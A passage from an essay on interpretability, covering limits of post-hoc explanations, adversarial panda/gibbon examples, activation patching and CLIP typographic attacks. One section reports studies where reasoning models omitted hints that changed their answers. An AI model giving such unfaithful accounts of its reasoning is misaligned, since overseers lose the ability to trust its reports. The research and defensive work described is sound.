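The proof for differentiable functions in general uses the same idea. For any such function g with the right output at x₀, and any finite sample of other inputs, we can draw a ball around x₀ that contains none of the sample. We can then change g only inside the ball, so that its slopes at x₀ match the explanation and its output at x₀ stays the same. The new function fits the explanation and agrees with g on the sample, so the explanation doesn't rule out any of g's outputs there.

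Limiting how steep the function may be doesn't prevent this, because the slope can still switch direction suddenly. The gradient becomes informative when the slopes are bounded and also change at a limited rate:

‖∇f(x) − ∇f(y)‖ ≤ β‖x − y‖

Suppose the slope in some direction is 3 at x₀. The slope in that direction is guaranteed to stay positive for a distance of 0.3 if β is 10, but only for 0.0003 if β is 10,000. The explanation is informative in both cases, but in the second it applies only to inputs extremely close to x₀.

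Other methods follow the same pattern. SHAP is uninformative for decision trees of unlimited depth but informative when depth is limited. A counterfactual x′ is informative even for very complex functions if it is guaranteed to be the nearest input with another label, because every closer input must then share the label of x₀. If x′ is merely some input with another label, the function can still assign any labels to the inputs around it. Practical searches don't guarantee that they find the nearest one. Even a guaranteed nearest counterfactual would show only the distance within which the label stays the same, not which property of the panda the network had used.

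Collecting more explanations doesn't help. Günther and colleagues prove that if one gradient, SHAP or ordinary counterfactual explanation is uninformative for these complex classes of functions, so is any finite number of them, because changing the function in a separate tiny region is enough to satisfy each one.

Their result on anchors shows how strict the standard is. An anchor, which is close to what people want from a criterion, is a rule such as "value A is above 3 and value B is below 7", together with the share of inputs meeting the rule that get the same label. For trees of unlimited depth, an anchor is informative only if it has no exceptions. Even one that holds for 99% of the inputs meeting its rule counts as uninformative, because the exceptions could include every input in the sample. Most people would be glad of a rule that is right 99% of the time, but the theorem covers only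 what an explanation guarantees. The researchers leave conclusions that hold with high probability to future work.

They also restrict their results to tabular data and leave images to later research. Applying the results to the panda is an analogy, though the argument about bending a function doesn't depend on what the inputs mean. A trained network is also one particular function, not an arbitrary member of a huge class, but usually nobody knows enough about it to rule out the awkward functions.

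Adversarial examples and failed gradient explanations have closely related but different causes. A label flips easily when the score changes a lot over a short distance, while a gradient explanation fails when the slopes of the score do. The simple classifier of 3s and 7s has only the first problem, since it is fragile even though its gradient describes it completely. Deep networks have both. When the score and its slopes can change within a distance that no person can see, an explanation computed for one picture may not hold for a near-identical one.

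### What the methods are good for

Günther and colleagues still consider post-hoc explanations a reasonable aid for exploring data and finding bugs, where an occasional false lead does little harm. If a heat map for a chest X-ray highlights a hospital's watermark, an engineer can cover the watermark and see whether the diagnosis changes. The evidence about whether the watermark matters comes from this test, which the map only helped the engineer choose. A patient or a court given only the map lacks that evidence.

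The methods also work better on smoother models. *On the Connection Between Adversarial Robustness and Saliency Map Interpretability* (2019) argues that readable gradient maps are a general property of networks that resist perturbations, rather than just a side effect of adversarial training. Günther and colleagues see a connection with their theorem, since a gradient describes a larger region around the input when the function changes slowly. They suggest giving users a limit on how fast the model's output can change along with the explanation. Calculating a limit tight enough to be useful is itself hard for a large image network.

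### Asking a model to explain itself in words

A user can ask a multimodal model why it chose a label. The answer will usually be fluent and may mention real details of the picture. But the model generates this explanation the same way as any other text, and nothing in that process forces the explanation to match the computation that produced the label.

Researchers test such accounts by introducing something that could change the model's answer and checking whether the model mentions it. In *Reasoning Models Don't Always Say What They Think*, Chen, Benton and colleagues (2025) added hints to multiple-choice questions and looked at cases where a hint changed the model's answer. Claude 3.7 Sonnet mentioned the hint in its written reasoning 25% of the time, and DeepSeek R1 39% of the time. The questions were text and both models are now old, so the percentages are weak evidence about current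 systems. But the results show that a model can write a plausible chain of reasoning that omits something that decided its answer.

In *A Closer Look at Bias and Chain-of-Thought Faithfulness of Large (Vision) Language Models*, Balasubramanian, Basu and Feizi (2025) ran tests of this kind on models that accept images, planting misleading cues in the text or the image. The models, even those specialised for reasoning, rarely mentioned the subtle image cues compared with explicit cues in the text.

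An adversarial perturbation is even harder to explain, because there may be no words for it. Qwen2.5-VL-7B answered "yes" to the question about monarch butterflies for one picture and "no" for the same picture shifted by two pixels. If it had justified the "yes" by citing the orange wings with black veins, that description would have been equally true of the shifted picture. People do something similar when they justify choosing a face they had actually rejected.

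A verbal explanation can be checked the same way as a heat map. If a model cites the black veins, someone can paint them out and ask again. If the answer stays the same, the veins were not necessary for it. If the answer changes, the veins may have mattered, but a network that changes its answer after a two-pixel shift might also have reacted to the paint.

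## What can be recovered from the network's internal activity

Anyone who has a network's weights can test an explanation by changing a number inside the network instead of painting over part of the picture. Mechanistic interpretability, the field that works this way, tries to find out which internal parts produce an output and what each of them computes. For the two panda pictures, it might show where in the network the tiny difference between the inputs becomes large enough to change the label, and whether a property that people can name is responsible.

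### Copying activity from one picture to the other

The main tool is activation patching. For the panda, it takes three runs:

1. Run the network on the original picture and save the activity of the part under test, such as one unit.
2. Run it on the altered copy, which gets the label "gibbon".
3. Run it on the altered copy again, but replace that part's activity with the saved numbers and let the later layers compute as usual.

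Let G be the panda logit minus the gibbon logit. *Projective Steering of In Situ-Identified Attention Heads Improves Directional Relation Prediction* (2026) gives the usual measure of how far the original answer returns:

recovery = (G_patched − G_altered) / (G_original − G_altered)

In the earlier linear example, the perturbation moved G from 0.3 to −0.29. If copying one part brings G back to 0.15, the recovery is 0.44/0.59, or 75%, and the label is "panda" again. The label returns here once recovery passes 49%.

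If a network's layers form a single chain, everything after a given layer depends only on that layer's output. Copying a whole layer's activity from the original image's run into the altered image's run therefore restores the original label whichever layer is copied, so the test can't show which layer caused the label to change. Researchers instead copy smaller parts, such as the activity of one unit or the activity for one region of the image. In ResNets and transformers, where each layer adds its output to a running total, they can also copy only what one layer adds.

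Adversarial examples suit this method because they come with a matched picture that differs only in the perturbation. For ordinary photographs, researchers have to make the second picture, for example by cutting out the animal and having another program fill the hole. One weakness of patching is that it mixes activity from two runs, and the mixture may be unlike anything the network produces for a real picture. *reward-lens* (2026), a software library for such experiments, cites a 2025 finding that some large patching effects are spurious for this reason. The library flags activity unusually far from the normal range.

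### Where the two pictures come apart

The two pictures are almost identical but get different labels, so the network's activity on them must diverge somewhere between input and output. Under PGD attack, the last stage of Gorton and Lewis's ResNet-18 had nearly three times as many active sparse-autoencoder entries as usual. *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Superposition* also gives the average number of active entries per picture at the earlier stages, which shows how the difference builds up.

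| Stage of the network | Ordinary pictures | FGSM (one step) | PGD (many steps) |
|---|---|---|---|
| First layer | 36.0 | 46.2 | 40.4 |
| Stage 1 | 32.9 | 42.4 | 42.1 |
| Stage 2 | 61.6 | 67.6 | 75.9 |
| Stage 3 | 72.8 | 75.0 | 101.5 |
| Stage 4 | 126.0 | 128.1 | 351.4 |

With PGD, the feature count exceeds that of ordinary pictures by 12% in the first layer and by 179% in the last stage. With FGSM, the excess shrinks from 28% to 2%. A large disturbance near the input can therefore fade, while a smaller one that PGD has tuned to the whole network builds up. These counts don't show that the extra features changed the label.

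Stevinson and colleagues came closer to a causal test with CLIP, a network trained on pictures and their captions to give each matching pair similar internal descriptions. CLIP labels a picture by finding which of several captions, such as "a photo of a panda", fits it best. The researchers replaced one layer's activity at a time with an autoencoder's reconstruction of it, then let the network continue. They used photographs that CLIP had labelled correctly and copies altered so that CLIP mislabelled them, with each pixel value changed by up to about five brightness steps. The table gives the percentage labelled correctly.

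| Pictures | No replacement | Layer 2 | Layer 5 | Layer 8 | Layer 11 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 100% | 99% | 99% | 99% | 86% |
| Adversarial | 0% | 2% | 1% | 1% | 11% |
| Random noise | 98% | 98% | 98% | 98% | 85% |

A reconstruction discards whatever the dictionary can't represent. If the perturbation had worked through the discarded part, replacing the layer with its reconstruction would have restored the correct labels, but it almost never did. Replacing layer 11 worked better but lost 14 points on the original pictures, so that reconstruction was probably just cruder. In the earlier layers, then, the dictionary entries carry whatever causes the error. The experiment doesn't show which entries are responsible or how many there are, and Stevinson and colleagues present it as preliminary.

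Patching has narrowed down the location of such errors in text classifiers. *Towards Inclusive Toxic Content Moderation* (2025) applied patching to programs that detect abusive writing, using text that an attack had altered to fool them. It identified a set of attention heads, the parallel units with which a transformer combines information from different positions. Switching these heads off improved accuracy on the altered text and preserved it on ordinary text. An engineer can use this result to decide where to intervene, but it doesn't show which property of the writing the heads responded to.

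### The apple labelled "iPod"

The best-known case in which examining a network's internal activity produced a reason for its answer also involves CLIP. When researchers at OpenAI stuck a paper label reading "iPod" on a Granny Smith apple, CLIP classified the photograph as "iPod".

*Multimodal Neurons in Artificial Neural Networks* (Goh et al., 2021) describes units in CLIP that respond to a concept in almost any form. One responds to photographs of spiders, to the comic-book hero Spider-Man and to the written word "spider". Another responds to money. According to the news site The Decoder, adding dollar signs to a picture of a poodle activated this unit and changed the label to "piggy bank". If a unit responds to both a thing and its name, a later layer can't distinguish the two from that unit's output alone. OpenAI said this kind of generalisation might be a weakness as well as a strength.

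Text written on an image can have a very strong effect on the label CLIP gives it. *Multimodal Neurons in Artificial Neural Networks* gives the example of a picture of a meerkat with "iPod" written across it eight times. CLIP gave "iPod" a probability of 95.5% and "meerkat" 0.2%.

According to this explanation, CLIP may label a picture with the name of another category if that name is written in the picture. This is close to a criterion, since anyone can apply it to a new photograph and test it by adding a handwritten name to the scene.

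A unit that responds to both forms makes the explanation plausible, but it doesn't prove that the word affects the label through that unit. Later studies traced how the word affects the label in transformer versions of CLIP. In *Dyslexify*, Hufe, Venhoff and colleagues (2025) trained two simple classifiers, called probes, on each layer's activity, one to identify the object in the picture and the other to identify the word written on it. The object probe's accuracy rose gradually from layer to layer, while the word probe's accuracy stayed low through the first half of the network and then rose suddenly, just after a few attention heads that concentrate on the text in the picture.

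Switching off a selection of these heads, at most 10.1% of the total, raised accuracy by up to 22.06% on pictures with misleading words and lowered it by less than 1% on ordinary ones. Hufe and colleagues could also strengthen or weaken the written word's influence on the label by making the heads draw more or less on the picture.

In *Seeing Through Circuits*, Żukowska, Stammer and colleagues (2026) found circuits for 13 misleading words. A circuit is a small set of connections between a network's parts that is enough to produce a given behaviour. They then weakened the activity that the words caused along those connections. With large words, the share of successful attacks fell from 39.1% to 2.8%, while accuracy on clean pictures fell only from 57.0% to 55.8%. Random circuits of the same size did not have this effect. In the tests with text around the edge of the picture, accuracy on clean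 pictures fell further, from 57.1% to 49.9%.

In this test, a large misleading word determined the network's label only 39.1% of the time, so the criterion identifies possible errors but isn't enough to predict the label of any one picture.

*Label-Free Localization and Test-Time Suppression of CLIP's Typographic Circuits* (Liu, Ye and colleagues, 2026) gives each attention head its own feature dictionary. Some entries responded to pictures that look alike, such as Siamese cats, and others to pictures that share only similar lettering, such as "Tamron" and "Tabor". Most heads contained mainly one kind of entry. Reducing the picture's influence on the heads that responded mainly to lettering improved accuracy under attack by up to 46.9%, and again lowered accuracy on ordinary pictures by about 1%.

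### Why that reason fits in a sentence

The iPod error is caused by written text in the image, a property people already had a name for. Researchers could write "iPod" on some pictures and not others, train a probe to detect the word, and look for attention heads that attend to it. Each of these steps requires knowing beforehand which property to vary.

With pixel noise, nobody knows what to vary, and the cause may be spread across too many small contributions to name. In the earlier example of superposition, 400 features that overlapped with a target feature each rose by 0.05. Each added 0.005 to the target's reading, for a total of 2. Copying the original value of any one of them back into the altered run would undo 0.25% of the change, and undoing half would take 200. A researcher who patched them one at a time would conclude that none mattered. A complete list of the features and their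 contributions would correctly explain the error, but nobody could use it to predict the label of the next photograph.

*Towards Robustness against Typographic Attack with Training-free Concept Localization* (2026) states the assumption behind this line of defence, which is that the weakness is located in a particular "typographic reading circuit" rather than spread evenly through the network. The experiments on CLIP support that assumption for written words. Comparable evidence for faint perturbations of photographs is hard to find, and the growing number of active features under PGD suggests that the assumption may be wrong for these perturbations.

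### Several accounts that fit equally well

Even if a researcher finds a circuit or feature that seems to explain a label, another researcher, or the same one using a different random seed, may find a different circuit or feature that fits equally well.

Pictures meant to show what a unit responds to can be misleading. To make one, a program starts from noise and adjusts the pixels along the gradient until the unit responds as strongly as possible, which is the same kind of search that produces adversarial examples. In *Don't Trust Your Eyes* (2023), Robert Geirhos and colleagues showed that they could alter a network so that these pictures showed whatever they liked, while the units behaved normally on photographs. They also found that unaltered networks process such pictures quite differently from photographs, so the pictures may reveal little about what a unit does in ordinary use.

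Collecting the real inputs that activate a unit most avoids that problem, but people may see meaning even in a random collection. Shalizi asked in 2014 how much they would see, and Shi and colleagues describe a 2021 study that tested this with sentences. Readers found a common pattern in 80% of the sets of sentences that most strongly activated single units of a language model, 82% of the sets for random directions in its activity, and only 14% of the sets picked at random. The low rate for random sets shows that readers weren't just imagining the patterns. But they found patterns about as often for random directions as for units, so finding one is no evidence that the network uses that unit as a feature.

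Circuits are not unique either. In *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once* (2025), Maxime Méloux and colleagues trained networks on simple logical functions. The networks were small enough to search exhaustively, and many different circuits reproduced a network's behaviour perfectly. A single circuit could also have several interpretations. Żukowska and colleagues found a milder version of this in large vision transformers. When they searched for one category's circuit using different samples of its pictures, the connections common to two circuits made up 60–80% of all those found in either. Two circuits of 100 connections each would therefore share between 75 and 89. They think the network itself has several overlapping routes to the same label, and suggest describing a range of plausible circuits instead of looking for a single true one.

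Feature dictionaries have the same difficulty, partly because of how autoencoders learn. Shi and colleagues describe a test on artificial data with two underlying features. Over a wide range of settings, a randomly constructed dictionary with 1,000 entries scored better on the autoencoder's own training objective than the best dictionary with two. An autoencoder can therefore improve its score by splitting one real feature into hundreds of entries. When two dictionaries were trained on a language model from different seeds, 94% of the entries in one had a close match in the other, but other training methods gave less stable results. Some studies found that groups of entries were reproducible even when the individual entries weren't.

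Even if only one explanation fits a network, it might not apply to another. If the training photographs of pandas nearly always contain bamboo, one network can rely on the eye patches and another on the leaves, and both will be equally accurate on a test set with the same bias. In 2020, Alexander D'Amour and colleagues demonstrated this kind of variation in ImageNet networks that differed only in their random seed. The networks were almost equally accurate on ordinary test photographs, but their accuracy differed much more on distorted ones. There may therefore be no general explanation of why neural networks label a particular image a gibbon, and each network may need its own.

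Non-uniqueness matters less to an engineer who wants to stop CLIP from reading labels, because any circuit that works will do. But someone who has been refused a loan or given a diagnosis wants to know which reason was decisive, and they can't learn that from two equally good accounts that name different reasons.

### Reading a feature and showing that it matters

Hufe and colleagues' probe of CLIP's last layer could identify the written word more than 99% of the time, but this alone doesn't show that CLIP used the word to choose its label. The evidence that it did came from switching off the heads.

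Shi and colleagues distinguish six kinds of claim about a feature. The table applies them to an imagined feature for a panda's black eye patches.

| Claim | What researchers would have to show |
|---|---|
| Representation | The layer's activity helps to predict whether the picture has eye patches |
| Accessibility | A stated type of decoder, such as a weighted sum, can read the feature to a stated accuracy |
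| Identification | They have found the direction that the network itself uses for eye patches |
| Functional substitution | Replacing the layer's activity with a reconstruction leaves the network's behaviour unchanged |
| Causal deployment | Changing the feature changes the label by the route they propose |
| Mechanistic faithfulness | The account predicts the results of new changes that played no part in building it |

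The claims need different evidence, and establishing one doesn't guarantee the next. The probes for written words support the first two. Stevinson and colleagues' reconstructions of CLIP's early layers support functional substitution. Switching off the heads that respond to written text supports causal deployment. Doing so also helped on collections of attacked pictures that were not used to choose the heads, which partly supports the last claim. There is no comparable evidence for the noise in the panda picture, for which researchers have not yet named a candidate feature.

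High scores on standard tests don't show that an autoencoder learned the directions in its dictionary. In one common test, a language model describes a dictionary entry and then predicts from the description when the entry will be active. Shi and colleagues cite a score of 0.90 for a trained dictionary and 0.87 for one whose directions stayed frozen at random values.

The size of a component also doesn't indicate its importance. Shi and colleagues describe an experiment in which researchers split a language model's activity for a concept into two components. The smaller one accounted for only 6–7% of the variation. When the researchers replaced it with the same component from another concept, that concept appeared in the model's top five answers 59% of the time, compared with 5% when they replaced everything else instead. So an autoencoder that reproduces 90% of a layer's activity could still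 miss the part that determines the label.

### Whether a short criterion exists

Researchers draw different conclusions from this record, and some expect better tools to recover the criteria. *Mechanistic Interpretability for Neural Networks* (2026) cites language-model behaviours whose mechanisms researchers have already worked out, such as continuing a repeated pattern or identifying which of two people in a sentence received something. It concludes that networks contain structured mechanisms that people can reverse-engineer, at least in some cases. The CLIP studies add an example from vision.

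In each of these successes, though, researchers could describe the behaviour before they looked for its mechanism. According to Shi and colleagues, Anthropic's researchers traced how an older language model, Claude 3.5 Haiku, answered a wider variety of prompts and judged the result satisfying for about a quarter of them. They added that even the successful cases captured only a small part of what the model was doing.

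Timothy Lillicrap and Konrad Kording argue in *What Does It Mean to Understand a Neural Network?* (2019) that people can hope to understand a network's design, training data and learning rule, but not the details of what it learns. Fewer than 100 lines of code can define a network that learns to recognise objects, but after training its knowledge is spread over millions of weights. If telling a thousand kinds of object apart takes millions of details, no short rule can contain them all, and better tools would not find one.

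The circuits for single categories are consistent with either view. Żukowska and colleagues kept almost all of a vision transformer's accuracy on a category with fewer than 10% of the connections. By their counting method, a standard network of that design has roughly 2,000 connections, so a circuit may contain up to 200, each carrying several hundred numbers. That is a much shorter description than the full trace, but it is far from a rule that a person could apply to a photograph.

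The two positions conflict less than they seem to, because a network that can't be described briefly can still make a particular mistake for a simple reason. One sentence can explain CLIP's mistake about this apple, even if it may be impossible to summarise everything CLIP has learned about apples. The optimists and sceptics disagree about how many errors can be explained so briefly. For faint perturbations, the evidence so far favours the sceptics. Ilyas and colleagues found that networks use predictive patterns that people don't see, and there may be no everyday words for such patterns even if someone isolates one. Adversarial training might make short explanations more common, since it removes some of these patterns and leaves ones that people can more often recognise.

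A third group would rather not search for criteria after training at all, and builds models whose decisions have to pass through named concepts. In a concept bottleneck model, one part of the network turns the input into a list of concept scores, and another part computes the answer from those scores, usually as a weighted sum. An animal classifier of this type might compute

panda score = 3 × (black eye patches) + 2 × (white face) + 1 × (round ears)

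Madsen, Ismail and colleagues (2026), in *Scaling Inherently Interpretable Language Models*, used a language model to test the usual objection that such a restriction makes a model weaker. They trained Steerling-8B, which has 8 billion weights, to pass its predictions through a layer built from a library of more than 33,000 concepts. Each output score is exactly the sum of the contributions from the concepts and a remainder. The model's average benchmark result was within about 10% of those of similar-sized open models that had used 2 to 16 times as much computation. In smaller experiments, the loss in performance from the concept layer stayed roughly constant as the models grew, and more of each prediction passed through the concepts in larger models.

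That is good evidence against the view that interpretability must require larger and larger trade-offs as models improve. But some of the prediction still passes through the unnamed remainder. Steerling-8B also works on text, where words already name many of the concepts, while nobody has a ready-made list of 33,000 properties that would account for the pixels of a photograph.

A concept layer would also leave part of the panda problem unsolved. The part of the network that turns pixels into concept scores is an ordinary neural network, so a perturbation can cause errors there too. The altered panda might then be labeled "gibbon" with the explanation that it has no black eye patches. That explanation would be short, readable and accurate about how the model reached its label. It would also be plainly false of the picture, so a person could at least see where the model had made a mistake.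 But explaining why the network failed to detect the eye patches would be as hard as explaining why GoogLeNet labeled the altered panda a gibbon.
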